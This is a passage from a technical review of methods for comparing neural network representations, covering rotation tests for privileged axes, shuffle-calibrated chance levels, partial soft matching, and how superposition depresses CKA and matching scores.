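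Kapoor and colleagues (2025) make this more precise for activity after a ReLU, which is never negative. If the activity fills the whole non-negative region, a rotation or reflection that keeps every point inside that region must have a matrix without negative entries. The matrix's columns have dot products of zero with each other, so without negative entries, no two columns can be nonzero in the same row. The matrix must then be a permutation, which can reorder the neurons but not mix them.

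The argument depends on the assumption that activity fills the region. If two neurons always fire in nearly equal amounts, so that their activity stays within 10 degrees of the diagonal, rotating that activity by up to 35 degrees either way produces no negative values. The argument also doesn't establish what lines up with the axes. A drop appears only if each network aligns features, or the same mixtures of features, with its neurons. The constraint makes the axes special within each network but doesn't guarantee that two networks use them in the same way.

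Yamins and Nayebi try to supply the missing step with a theorem that if two networks are linearly aligned at two adjacent layers, the units used by the task must match. The share of matched axes is at least the smallest number of nonlinear units that the task requires at that layer, divided by the layer's width. If a task needs at least 128 such units and the layer has 512, the theorem guarantees a match for only a quarter of the layer's units. A second set of theorems shows that if two minimal solutions to a hard task are linearly equivalent at the last layer, they are equivalent at all earlier layers too.

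This explanation relies on hard tasks having few good solutions. The finding that most similarity appears in the first epoch, before the networks have solved the task, counts against it as an account of how real networks converge. The finding doesn't contradict the theorems, because it concerns geometry early in training and they concern the axes of finished networks. The images and the architecture may produce the shared geometry early, and the nonlinearity may then fix the axes, but experiments haven't yet established this order.

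Transformers allow a sharper test. Each block reads the residual stream through one set of weights and adds its result back through another, and no nonlinearity acts on the stream's individual coordinates. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights to compensate would therefore leave the outputs unchanged, apart from complications with normalization. If unit-by-unit nonlinearities are the only cause of shared axes, rotation should not lower the matching score in the residual stream, but it should still lower it in the hidden layers of the feed-forward blocks, where an activation function acts on each neuron.

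Vision transformers fit the first prediction. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) compared copies of ViT-B/16 using the vector that summarizes the image at each layer, and found that matching scores before and after rotation were statistically indistinguishable. They partly attribute this to transformers' use of GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that allows small negative values. That explanation seems weaker than the one about the residual stream, because GELU, like ReLU, acts on each neuron separately and so breaks the symmetry.

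Results for language models are less clear-cut. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models from six families on 627 sentences. They used semi-matching with absolute correlations, choosing partners on some sentences and scoring them on others. They rotated each model in turn and averaged the results. With the small model Pythia-160M as the reference, the average score fell from 0.27 on the original axes to 0.25 after a full rotation. The average drop was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and scores fell in all 12 pairs. A second Pythia-160M trained from another seed scored higher (0.30), but its drop was about the same size.

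de Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and the original axes fell well short of it. They therefore call the axes "partially canonical". This third value is worth computing in any rotation test, because a small drop means something different when no rotation could have done much better.

De Varda and colleagues mention that operations acting on each coordinate separately, and the Adam optimizer, could favor particular axes in a stream without unit-by-unit nonlinearities. Layer normalization, for example, usually multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. Adam adapts the step size for each weight separately, so the training path depends on the choice of axes even where the network's function doesn't. Neither is a confirmed cause of the drop.

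The studies of vision and language models may conflict less than they seem to. A drop of 0.02 would be easy to miss in one pair of models with a dozen layers. The signs of residual-stream coordinates may also be arbitrary, in which case the signed matching used for the vision transformers would miss about half of any shared axes, while absolute correlations would find them all. Running the same test on the residual stream and the feed-forward neurons of one transformer would separate the proposed causes better than comparing transformers with convolutional networks.

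### What a drop says about the units

A drop is evidence that two networks share axes more than chance would produce, but it gives little information about how many they share. Suppose that 26 of 512 whitened units have an exact counterpart and the rest match only at the floor of 0.13. The original score would be 0.18, about a third higher than the rotated score, although only 5% of the units correspond. The distribution of correlations among the matched pairs would show how few units correspond, which can't be seen from the average.

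A drop in the matching score after rotation also doesn't show that the shared units are interpretable. In the four-picture example, each neuron in network b responds to a mixture of disc and red. Two copies of b have a matching score of 1, and rotating one copy by 45 degrees lowers it to 0.71. Two copies of network a, which has one neuron for disc and one for red, have the same scores before and after the rotation. Khosla and Williams say that, as far as they can tell, most hidden units are not semantically meaningful. The matching images from the ResNet18 experiment don't show that units are interpretable either, since two neurons can respond most strongly to the same image and both still respond to several unrelated things.

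de Varda and colleagues treat convergence and content as separate claims and test the second by replacing the other network with labeled properties of language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is. Correlations with these properties also fell under rotation. This is better evidence for interpretable axes than a drop between two networks, but only for the properties tested, and a unit that favors one property may still respond to many others.

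Rotation can also lower the score when features are in superposition. In the stripes network, two neurons carry three features. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, two copies with the same mixing matrix score 1, and rotating one by 45 degrees lowers the score to 0.70. The score drops because both copies arrange the features among their neurons in the same way. If the arrangements differed, the score could be low before any rotation, because soft matching depends on how features are arranged, as Longon and colleagues note. A flat curve therefore does not prove that two networks have learned different features.

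## Setting chance levels and leaving units unmatched

Rotating one network shows whether two networks share axes, given whatever geometry they have in common, but not what their matching score would be if they had nothing in common. That score is above zero because the best of many chance correlations is nearly always positive. Matching can also understate similarity when only some units have counterparts. Soft matching still has to pair the rest, which lowers the average.

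### How high chance correlations can be

Suppose the responses of two networks are unrelated Gaussian noise. Over $M$ inputs, the correlation between a unit of one network and a unit of the other is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt M$, or 0.032 for 1,000 inputs. But semi-matching takes the largest of many such correlations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give a standard approximation for the expected maximum of independent Gaussian draws. For $K$ candidate partners, it comes to

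$$\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\left(\sqrt{2\ln K}-\frac{\ln\ln K+\ln 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\ln K}}\right)$$

With 10,000 candidates, the part in brackets is 3.74, so the expected best correlation over 1,000 inputs is about 0.12. More exact calculations for other sizes give these values:

| Candidates | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
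| 10,000 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The chance level rises slowly with the number of candidates and falls quickly with the number of inputs. It is slightly lower for one-to-one and soft matching, as is also the case after a rotation.

Sparse latents can score far above these values by chance. Suppose two unrelated SAEs have 10,000 latents each, and every latent fires on a single random input out of 1,000. For any latent in one SAE, about ten latents in the other fire on the same input and correlate with it at exactly 1. The semi-matching score is therefore almost 1, although the SAEs are unrelated. If each latent instead fires equally strongly on five random inputs, a pair of latents correlates at 0.20 if they share one input and at 0.40 if they share two. Among 10,000 candidates, there is usually at least one that shares two, so the expected best correlation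 is 0.37, three times the Gaussian value.

### Choosing partners on one set of inputs and scoring on another

The simplest remedy is to use different inputs for choosing partners and for computing the score:

1. Split the inputs into five parts, called folds. Keep related inputs together, such as all tokens from one document or all positions from one image.
2. Set one fold aside. Compute the cross-correlation matrix $C$ on the other four, and use it to choose each unit's partner (or the plan $P$, for soft matching).
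3. Compute $C$ again on the fold set aside, and average the entries for the partners already chosen.
4. Repeat this for every fold, and report the mean and the spread.

Suppose each unit's partner is chosen using one set of inputs and the pair is scored on another. If the networks are unrelated, the chosen partners are no better than any others on the new inputs, so the expected score is 0 regardless of the number of candidates. If the networks are related, the held-out score is usually slightly too low, because noise sometimes makes a worse partner look like the best one.

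A latent that never fires in the held-out fold has no defined correlation there. If a latent is silent in any fold, Longon and colleagues therefore delete it from all folds before scoring. This can remove many latents that are rare but not dead. With 1,000 inputs in five folds, a latent that fires on five random inputs has about a 96% chance of missing at least one fold. The score then mostly describes common latents, so papers should report how many latents were deleted alongside it. Using more inputs is better than deleting rare latents, when feasible.

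Longon and colleagues report the mean and standard error over five folds. The standard error estimates how much the score depends on the sample of inputs. It is probably a little too small, because any two folds share most of the data used to choose partners. It doesn't measure how much the score would vary between training runs, so a claim about an architecture needs several pairs of independently trained networks.

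### Shuffled inputs and calibrated scores

One can also measure the chance level directly by shuffling the rows of one response matrix, so that network a's response to the red disc might be paired with network b's response to the blue square. Each unit keeps all its activations, and therefore how often it fires, but the shuffle removes any relation between the networks. The resulting chance level is therefore right for sparse latents too, unlike the one from the Gaussian formula.

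Gröger and colleagues turn this into a general procedure. They compute the real score $s_{\text{obs}}$, then shuffle $K$ times and recompute the score each time ($K$ now counts shuffles, not candidates). The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffled scores}\ge s_{\text{obs}}}{K+1}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the value that about 5% of all $K+1$ scores exceed. With 200 shuffles, it is the 191st of the 201 scores in ascending order. The calibrated score is

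$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right)$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, usually 1. A perfect score stays at 1, and everything up to the threshold becomes 0.

Calibration can reverse a ranking. Suppose a wide layer scores 0.35 with a threshold of 0.25, and a narrow layer scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.13. Their calibrated scores are 0.13 and 0.20, so the narrow layer ranks higher.

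Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. In their tests, thresholds stabilized at about 50 shuffles and calibrated scores at 100 to 200. The number of shuffles also determines the lowest possible p-value, which is 1/201 for 200 shuffles. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card, because each shuffle only reorders the tables of input pairs. Soft matching would take far more computation, since every shuffle requires a new plan.

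The shuffling procedure was tested on CCA, CKA, RSA, Procrustes distance and nearest-neighbor measures, but not on matching scores. It should work for them too, since it needs only a function that returns a score. The shuffled data must go through every step that the real data went through. For an ordinary semi-matching score, this means choosing partners again after each shuffle. Keeping the partners from the real data would give shuffled scores near 0, and the real score would then look significant even if the data were only noise.

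The same condition applies to choosing layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score, which favors deep networks because they have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues simulated networks of pure noise with 2 to 128 layers each, and the highest CKA rose with the number of layers. Calibrating each pair separately before taking the maximum didn't remove the rise. They removed it by applying the same shuffle to all layers of one network, taking the maximum over all pairs, and comparing the real maximum with the maxima from these shuffles.

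Shuffling individual inputs is valid only if they are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information when the networks are unrelated. Tokens from the same document aren't exchangeable with tokens from other documents, so shuffling them individually can make the p-value too small. Gröger and colleagues advise restricting the shuffles for grouped data, for example by moving whole groups.

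### How calibration changes trends across models

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations become more alike as the models grow, even between image models and text models. Gröger and colleagues tested this again with 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. They compared language models from three families with vision models from five, and took the best pair of layers for each of the 204 pairs of models. Layer widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number.

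For each measure, they computed the correlation between the language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbors | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The last measure finds each input's ten nearest neighbors in both networks and counts how many are the same. Its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, regardless of width, so calibration hardly changes the score. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs.

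Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together but not on their overall geometry, so they rename the hypothesis "Aristotelian". The evidence that width and depth inflated the trend is strong, particularly because debiased CKA, which already corrects for width, lost the rest of its trend when they also calibrated the choice of layers. But correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 aren't zero, so some of the trend in overall geometry may be real.

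The models still looked related after calibration. All 204 pairs had p-values below 0.05 for both kinds of measure, and most had 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. A low p-value shows only that some relation exists, and with enough inputs even a very weak relation is significant.

Chance affects the score even when the networks are related. Gröger and colleagues prove this for two networks whose units each combine a shared signal with independent noise. If half the variance is shared, linear CKA over unlimited inputs is 0.25. With a fixed number of inputs, it approaches 1 as the layers get wider. A significance test therefore isn't enough for comparing scores between layers of different widths.

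A shuffled baseline is also a low bar. For example, the early layers of a trained and an untrained network can be similar enough to beat it easily. Different baselines rule out different explanations:

| Baseline | What a higher score is evidence for |
|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | some relation between the networks |
| Untrained networks on the same inputs | similarity that comes from training |
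| Randomly rotated axes | agreement between individual units |

The chance levels from rotating units and shuffling inputs can differ widely. For two identical networks with 512 whitened units, the rotated semi-matching score is about 0.13 regardless of the number of inputs, while the shuffled score is 0.03 with 10,000 inputs. A score of 0.10 could then be highly significant against shuffled inputs without being evidence that individual units correspond. For latents, Longon and colleagues add a control with randomly initialized SAEs.

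### Partial soft matching

None of these baselines corrects for units with no counterpart. A researcher who finds a soft-matching score of 0.4 doesn't know whether all the units match moderately well or 40% match perfectly and the rest not at all. In their 2026 paper, Kapoor and colleagues address this by letting part of the weight stay unmatched. Let $w$ be the matched share, a number between 0 and 1. The plan now has to satisfy

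$$P_{ij}\ge0,\qquad \sum_jP_{ij}\le\frac1{N_a},\qquad \sum_iP_{ij}\le\frac1{N_b},\qquad \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}=w$$

Partial soft matching turns the required row and column sums into upper limits and sets the total weight to $w$ instead of 1. It picks the plan with the highest weighted sum of correlations. Setting $w=1$ gives ordinary soft matching.

An ordinary solver can find this plan if one adds a dummy unit to each network. Each dummy has weight $1-w$. The transport cost is zero between a dummy and the other network's real units, and high enough between the two dummies that the solver never matches them. Weight matched to a dummy counts as unmatched. The weights are no longer uniform, so the solver needs them as explicit inputs.

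The networks u and v from the section on matching scores show the effect. Unit u1 has correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 with the units of v, and u2 has correlations of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3. The cost in the table is the sum of $P_{ij}(1-C_{ij})$.

| Matched share $w$ | Weighted sum of correlations | Sum divided by $w$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 1/2 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| 2/3 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
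| 5/6 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Up to a share of 2/3, the plan uses only v1 and v2, which match well. Beyond that, it also has to use v3, whose best correlation is 0.3, so the cost rises much faster.

Kapoor and colleagues use this bend, or elbow, to choose the matched share. They compute the cost $\zeta_i$ for evenly spaced shares $w_i$ and pick the share with the largest second difference:

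$$|\zeta_{i+1}-2\zeta_i+\zeta_{i-1}|$$

In the example, this is largest at $w=2/3$, so v3 stays unmatched.

When the networks differ in size, the matched share isn't the share of units with a counterpart. In one simulation, Kapoor and colleagues compared a network of 120 units with one of 190. In each network, 100 units had a counterpart in the other and the rest were noise. Each unit in the larger network has a weight of 1/190, so the 100 true pairs can carry at most 100/190 of the weight, or 0.53, even though 83% of the smaller network's units have a counterpart. The elbow rule set the matched share at 0.47, a little below this maximum, and the plan left out the noise units.

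### Is the score divided by the matched share?

Kapoor and colleagues describe their correlation score as the average correlation between paired neurons, but the formula they print is the weighted sum, which must be divided by $w$ to give that average. In the example, leaving v3 unmatched lowers the sum from 0.65 to 0.55 but raises the average from 0.65 to 0.83.

Their published numbers indicate that they did divide by $w$. In a simulation described below, the same two networks score 0.715 with partial matching and 0.339 with ordinary matching. Suppose 0.715 were an undivided sum. No correlation exceeds 1, so the matched share would have to be at least 0.715, leaving at most 0.285 of the weight unmatched. Matching this remainder could lower the sum by at most 0.285, even if all its correlations were −1. The ordinary score would then be at least 0.43, above the reported 0.339. Anyone reimplementing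 the score should divide by $w$ and state that they did.

### Choosing between two models

Kapoor and colleagues built a simulation to show that ordinary soft matching can favor the wrong model. The reference network has 100 units. Model A has a counterpart for each of them, plus 60 noise units. Model B has 100 units, 80 of which have counterparts in the reference network. The two units in each pair depend on the same few hidden factors but with independently drawn weights, so they aren't exact copies.

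| Score with the reference network | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soft matching | 0.339 | 0.415 |
| Partial soft matching | 0.715 | 0.645 |

The ordinary score ranks B above A, but the partial score ranks A first. Kapoor and colleagues count A as the correct choice because it shares more units with the reference.

True pairs can carry at most 0.625 (100/160) of the weight in A and 0.80 in B. If everything else contributed nothing to the ordinary scores, the true pairs would have an average correlation of about 0.54 in A and 0.52 in B. The true pairs are therefore about equally good in both models, and A has a lower ordinary score because noise takes up more of its weight.

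The reason the partial score is 0.07 higher for A is less clear. Dividing by the matched share removes the number of pairs from the score, so having 100 counterparts instead of 80 gives A no direct advantage. The difference probably depends on which pairs the elbow rule kept. A partial score measures only how well the kept units match, so the matched share is also needed to show how many match.

Semi-matching from the reference to each model should also favor A, since every reference unit has a counterpart in A. Semi-matching needs no elbow rule, and scoring in the opposite direction would reveal the 60 noise units. Partial matching is more useful when both networks have units without counterparts and the researcher wants to identify them.

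### Matching brain areas between people

Brain scans can be used to test matching because the correct answer is partly known. A voxel in one visual area should match a voxel in the same area of another person's brain. Kapoor and colleagues used scans of two people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, made while they looked at photographs, and split three early visual areas (V1, V2 and V3) into ventral (v) and dorsal (d) halves. For every pair of these regions, they pooled the voxels, matched them between the two people, and computed the precision, which is the share of matched voxels whose match was in the same region.

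They also tried a simpler method, which drops voxels with a low noise ceiling. The noise ceiling measures how consistently a voxel responds to repeats of the same photograph. The table shows six of the 15 combinations, with the share of voxels kept in parentheses.

| Regions | Ordinary soft matching | Partial soft matching | Noise ceiling of at least 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1d + V2v | 0.881 | 0.971 (71%) | 0.906 (89%) |
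| V2d + V3v | 0.833 | 0.971 (42%) | 0.863 (88%) |
| V1v + V1d | 0.839 | 0.905 (76%) | 0.855 (94%) |
| V1v + V3d | 0.882 | 0.890 (98%) | 0.913 (91%) |
| V3v + V3d | 0.814 | 0.822 (99%) | 0.852 (88%) |
| V1v + V2v | 0.677 | 0.680 (99%) | 0.695 (88%) |

Partial matching had higher precision than ordinary matching in all 15 combinations, but the gain was often tiny. It beat the noise-ceiling cut in six combinations, tied with it in one, and did worse in eight. In exactly the nine combinations where it did not beat the cut, the elbow rule had kept 98% or 99% of the voxels, so partial matching had removed almost nothing. The weak results therefore seem to come more from the elbow rule than from partial matching itself.

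Precision also doesn't count the correct matches that partial matching discards. For V2d and V3v, ordinary matching put 83% of all voxels in the right region. Partial matching kept only 42% of the voxels and put 97% of those in the right region, so it placed about 41% of all voxels correctly. Partial matching is therefore useful for finding a reliable set of pairs but not for mapping a whole area.

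A second result suggests that partial matching correctly drops unreliable voxels. As Kapoor and colleagues lowered the share of voxels to be matched, the mean noise ceiling of the voxels still matched rose steadily, although the method never used the noise ceilings. This is expected if the method works, because unreliable voxels can't correlate strongly with anything. They found the same pattern in a second pair of people.

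### Ranking units without repeated deletion

A greedy method can also find the poorly matched units by deleting them one at a time. It recomputes the soft matching with each unit left out in turn, permanently deletes the unit whose removal improves the score most, and repeats. Kapoor and colleagues compared this method with partial matching on early, middle and late layers of two ResNet-18 image classifiers, and on the six brain regions. When both methods dropped the same share of units, the units kept by each had nearly the same alignment scores.

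Partial matching needs one computation for each matched share, while greedy deletion needs a new one for every remaining unit at every step, or 131,328 for a layer of 512 units. Kapoor and colleagues give the running time of greedy deletion as $O(n^4\log n)$, but the nested loops in their pseudocode imply roughly $n^5\log n$. The pseudocode also removes the unit with the smallest change in score, which is correct only if the "score" is a distance. With a correlation score, it would delete the best-matched units first.

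They treat greedy deletion as the ground truth, but removing one unit at a time doesn't guarantee the best final set. Partial matching finds the exact best plan for the share it matches, so a small disagreement with greedy deletion wouldn't necessarily mean that partial matching is wrong.

A ranking method that takes less compute did badly, so it isn't a safe substitute for partial matching. It computes one ordinary soft-matching plan, uses the plan to blend one network's units into predictions of the other's, and keeps the units with the highest correlations in each direction. Kapoor and colleagues say it did badly because individual correlations don't capture the structure of the whole matching. Another likely reason is that the method selects units separately in each network, so it may keep a unit but drop its partner.

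The images that most activate matched units give some independent support for the matches, since the matching never used these images. Kapoor and colleagues made them by starting from an input image and repeatedly adjusting its pixels to increase one channel's activation at the center position. They also moved and cropped the image at random to avoid patterns that work only in one exact place. The images were nearly identical for the best-matched pairs and different for the worst, but this comparison rests on a few examples from each group, judged by eye. A numerical measure of image similarity over all pairs would show whether the images diverge gradually as matches get worse or whether there is a real boundary between matched and unmatched units.

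### The costs of leaving units out

Partial soft matching does not satisfy the triangle inequality. In an example from Khosla and Williams, networks X and Y have nothing in common, and network Z contains all the units of both. With a matched share of 1/2, every unit of X can send half its weight to its copy in Z, so the distance between X and Z is 0. The distance between Y and Z is also 0, but the distance between X and Y is 0.5. Ordinary soft matching avoids this violation. Clustering networks by their partial distances could give misleading groups. Kapoor and colleagues point to a 2024 variant that satisfies the triangle inequality, but they leave its use to future work.

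The elbow rule fails when the cost curve bends smoothly, because the largest second difference is mostly numerical noise. Kapoor and colleagues say a common sign of failure is that the rule chooses a share at either end of the curve, as it did in the nine brain comparisons that kept nearly everything. They advise plotting the curve and checking how sharp the elbow is. If there is no clear elbow, they suggest using the area under the curve to summarize the scores across all matched shares.

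The average match score never falls as the matched share shrinks, because the plan drops the weakest matches first, so a higher partial score is not in itself evidence of a better match, even with a clear elbow. For two unrelated layers of 512 units compared on 1,000 inputs, the average chance correlation rises from just under 0.10 when every unit must have a partner to about 0.15 for the single best pair. Partial scores are therefore comparable only at the same matched share, or as whole curves. If the elbow rule sets the share, each shuffled comparison must also choose its own elbow, or the chance level will be wrong. Choosing the plan and the share on one set of inputs and scoring them on another removes the boost from selecting chance correlations, and also shows whether the same units are left out each time.

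## Why superposition lowers scores between networks with the same features

Two networks can learn the same features and still have no matching neurons, because each network spreads the features over its neurons differently. This can easily happen under superposition, where a network has more features than neurons, so it has to mix them. Partial matching, which helps when only some neurons have counterparts, can't help in this case.

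Suppose two networks represent the same $F$ features, so that $Y_a = ZA_a$ and $Y_b = ZA_b$. Suppose also that the features are whitened, meaning that the columns of $Z$ are centered, uncorrelated and of unit length ($Z^\top Z = I$). The networks then differ only in their mixing matrices, so a measure of shared features should give them a perfect score.

### Neuron correlations depend only on the mixing

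Under these assumptions, the cross-correlation matrix becomes

$$C = Y_a^\top Y_b = A_a^\top Z^\top Z A_b = A_a^\top A_b$$

and the features drop out. Each column of a mixing matrix lists how strongly one neuron draws on each feature. If these columns have unit length, the correlation between two neurons is the dot product of their lists of weights, so every matching score depends on how the networks mix their features.

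Longon and colleagues work out two cases. In one, network a has a separate neuron for each feature, and each neuron of network b mixes three features equally. The weights in b must be $1/\sqrt3$ for its columns to have unit length. A neuron in b therefore correlates at 0.58 with each of the three neurons in a that represent its features, and at 0 with a's other neurons. For an equal mixture of $n$ features, the highest correlation is $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.32 for ten features and 0.10 for a hundred.

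In the other case, both networks mix their features in pairs, but network b's pairs are shifted by one. Network a's neurons respond to features (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, while network b's respond to (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on. The weights are $1/\sqrt2$, so two neurons with one feature in common correlate at 0.5, which is the highest correlation any neuron has with a neuron in the other network.

Rotation-invariant scores also fall. The table gives the scores for 12 features, where the last pair in the shifted network wraps around to feature 1.

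| Networks compared | Soft matching | Linear CKA | Regression $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 single-feature neurons and 4 neurons that mix three each | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1 from the 12 to the 4, 0.33 the other way |
| 6 neurons with pairs and 6 with shifted pairs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the earlier example, CKA was 1 even though the two networks mixed disc and red differently, because both had as many neurons as features and one was a rotated copy of the other. In the shifted pairs, network a has a neuron for the sum of features 1 and 2, but none of its activity depends on their difference. Network b discards different directions of feature space. Rotating the neurons can't recover a discarded direction, so superposition can lower CKA and regression scores too. Regression gives a perfect score only when predicting from the network with a neuron for every feature, since weighted sums of those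 neurons can reproduce any mixture.

Longon and colleagues' claim that a perfect matching score stays perfect when neurons' signs are flipped is true only for absolute correlations. With signed correlations, if two identical networks each have 100 uncorrelated neurons, flipping the signs of half the neurons in one network lowers the score to 0.50, and flipping all of them lowers it to 0.

### Linear CKA compares how features overlap

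Putting $Y = ZA$ into the formula for linear CKA removes $Z$ in the same way:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|A_a^\top A_b\|_F^2}{\|A_a^\top A_a\|_F\,\|A_b^\top A_b\|_F}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(G_b^2)}},\qquad G=AA^\top$$

The Gram matrix $G$ has a row and a column for each feature. Its diagonal entries measure how strongly the network represents each feature, and the other entries measure interference, which is how much two features overlap in activity space. Liu and colleagues derive that, for a large number of inputs, the CKA between two networks is the cosine of the angle between their Gram matrices, and representational similarity analysis (RSA) gives the same value.

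The stripes network from the first section, which has two neurons and three features, makes this concrete. Its direction for stripes lies halfway between those for disc and red. A second network might instead put red halfway between disc and stripes. With the features in the order disc, red, stripes, the Gram matrices are

$$G_a=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.71\\0&1&0.71\\0.71&0.71&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_b=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.71&0\\0.71&1&0.71\\0&0.71&1\end{pmatrix}$$

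The entrywise products of the two tables add up to 4, and the squared entries of each table add up to 5, so CKA is 0.80. One-to-one matching also gives 0.80, and regression gives an $R^2$ of 0.72. Both networks represent all three features equally strongly and differ only in which pairs of features interfere.

### Independent mixing: about one neuron's worth per feature

How low CKA falls in a large network depends on how similar the two mixing matrices are. Liu and colleagues calculate CKA for matrices with independent random entries, as if the two networks' feature arrangements were unrelated. Let the entries come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let both networks have $N$ neurons.

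Each entry of $A_a^\top A_b$ is a sum of $F$ random products, so its expected square is $F$. There are $N^2$ entries, and the numerator is about $N^2F$. In the denominator, the off-diagonal entries of $A_a^\top A_a$ also have an expected square of $F$. But each of the $N$ diagonal entries is a sum of $F$ squares, and its expected square is $F^2+2F$. The denominator is therefore about $N(N-1)F+N(F^2+2F)=NF(N+F+1)$, and

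$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{N^2F}{NF(N+F+1)}=\frac{N}{N+F+1}\approx\frac NF\quad\text{for } N\ll F$$

Liu and colleagues write the last ratio as $m/n$, for $m$ neurons and $n$ features. With 100 neurons and 1,000 features, CKA is about 0.09, even though the networks share all their features.

Random mixing can lower the score this much, even though it doesn't distort distances between inputs very much, when the inputs are all about equally far apart before mixing. With 100 neurons, mixing typically changes a squared distance by about 14%. If the 1,000 features are whitened and normally distributed, the squared distances between inputs vary by only about 4.5% before mixing. Most of the variation in the measured distances then comes from the mixing, which differs between the networks. The share that comes from the features is $0.045^2/(0.045^2+0.14^2)$, or about 0.09.

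Regression has a simple geometric description in this setting. A network of $N$ neurons keeps a random $N$-dimensional subspace of the $F$-dimensional feature space. Whatever part of the other network's activity lies in that subspace is predictable, and the rest is not. A random subspace captures on average a share $N/F$ of the variance, so

$$R^2(a\to b)\approx\frac{N_a}{F}\qquad\text{for } N_a\le F$$

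Only the width of the predicting network matters. Papers that report the correlation between predicted and actual activity instead of $R^2$ will give a higher figure for the same result, about 0.32 when $R^2$ is 0.10.

The correlation between two neurons is approximately normally distributed with standard deviation $1/\sqrt F$, and semi-matching takes the best of $N$ such correlations. The table compares the scores for 1,000 shared features and unlimited inputs.

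| Neurons in each network | Linear CKA | Regression $R^2$ | Semi-matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.12 |

The regression score reaches 1 once there are as many neurons as features, because the mixing is then invertible. CKA is still only 0.50 at that width, because a random square matrix stretches some directions much more than others and the two networks stretch different ones. So a low CKA between networks with the same features isn't always due to superposition. Matching scores hardly recover at any width, because extra neurons only add more random mixtures to choose from.

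The CKA formula has the same form as the chance level for two layers of unrelated noise, $N/(N+M)$, with features in place of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, two layers of 100 neurons would score about 0.09 from noise alone. Shuffling the inputs or using debiased CKA is needed to tell a weak score caused by superposition from no relation at all.

### Simulations and a reversed ranking

Liu and colleagues checked the formulas on 16,384 artificial inputs with 1,000 features. For each input, they drew every feature at random between 0 and 1, kept the $K$ largest and set the rest to zero, with $K$ between 2 and 64. They used two random matrices to mix the same features into two sets of neurons, and averaged the scores over 200 pairs of matrices for each number of neurons. The RSA, linear CKA and regression scores closely matched the predictions and rose with the number of neurons.

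They measured width in units of $K\ln(F/K)$, roughly the number of neurons needed to recover the features. For $K=2$, this is only about 12 neurons, where the predicted CKA is 0.01. Sparsity does not directly affect the CKA formula, but it determines whether the features can be recovered despite the low score.

A low score would do little harm if it were equally low for every pair of networks. But width affects it, so a comparison can rank networks in the wrong order of feature overlap. Suppose each network has $L$ features, of which the two have a share $u$ in common. The entries of $A_a^\top A_b$ now add up only the common features, and the same calculation gives

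$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx u\,\sqrt{\frac{N_a}{N_a+L+1}\cdot\frac{N_b}{N_b+L+1}}$$

For example, a reference network might have 450 neurons and 1,000 features. A narrow candidate for comparison has 150 neurons and the same 1,000 features. A wide candidate has 450 neurons and 1,000 features, only 700 of which are also in the reference.

$$\text{narrow: }\ \sqrt{\frac{450}{1451}\cdot\frac{150}{1151}}=0.201\qquad\qquad \text{wide: }\ 0.7\cdot\frac{450}{1451}=0.217$$

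CKA ranks the wide candidate first, although it lacks 300 of the reference's features. It would do so for any overlap above about 65%.

Liu and colleagues found such rank inversions in simulations with 8,192 inputs. They set one network's width to $3K\ln(L/K)$, varied the other's from a third of that width to the full width, and tried overlaps from 70% to 100%. Their sparsest setting, with 5% of features active, gives the widths of 450 and 150 used above. The effect depends on these choices. With 20% of features active, the widths are about 966 and 322, and the formula gives the pair with 70% overlap a score just below that of the fully overlapping pair (0.344 against 0.346).

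Regression scores depend on which network predicts the other. If the reference predicts the candidates, the predictor's width is the same in both comparisons, and $R^2$ is 0.45 for the narrow candidate and 0.315 for the wide one, which is the correct order. If the candidates predict the reference, $R^2$ is 0.15 for the narrow candidate and 0.315 for the wide one, which reverses the order by a much larger margin than CKA does. Neuroscientists usually use this second direction, with candidate models predicting a brain.

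### Why the features may still be recoverable

When a network has fewer neurons than features, infinitely many combinations of feature strengths produce the same activity. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, shows that the original combination can still be recovered if only a few features are active at a time.

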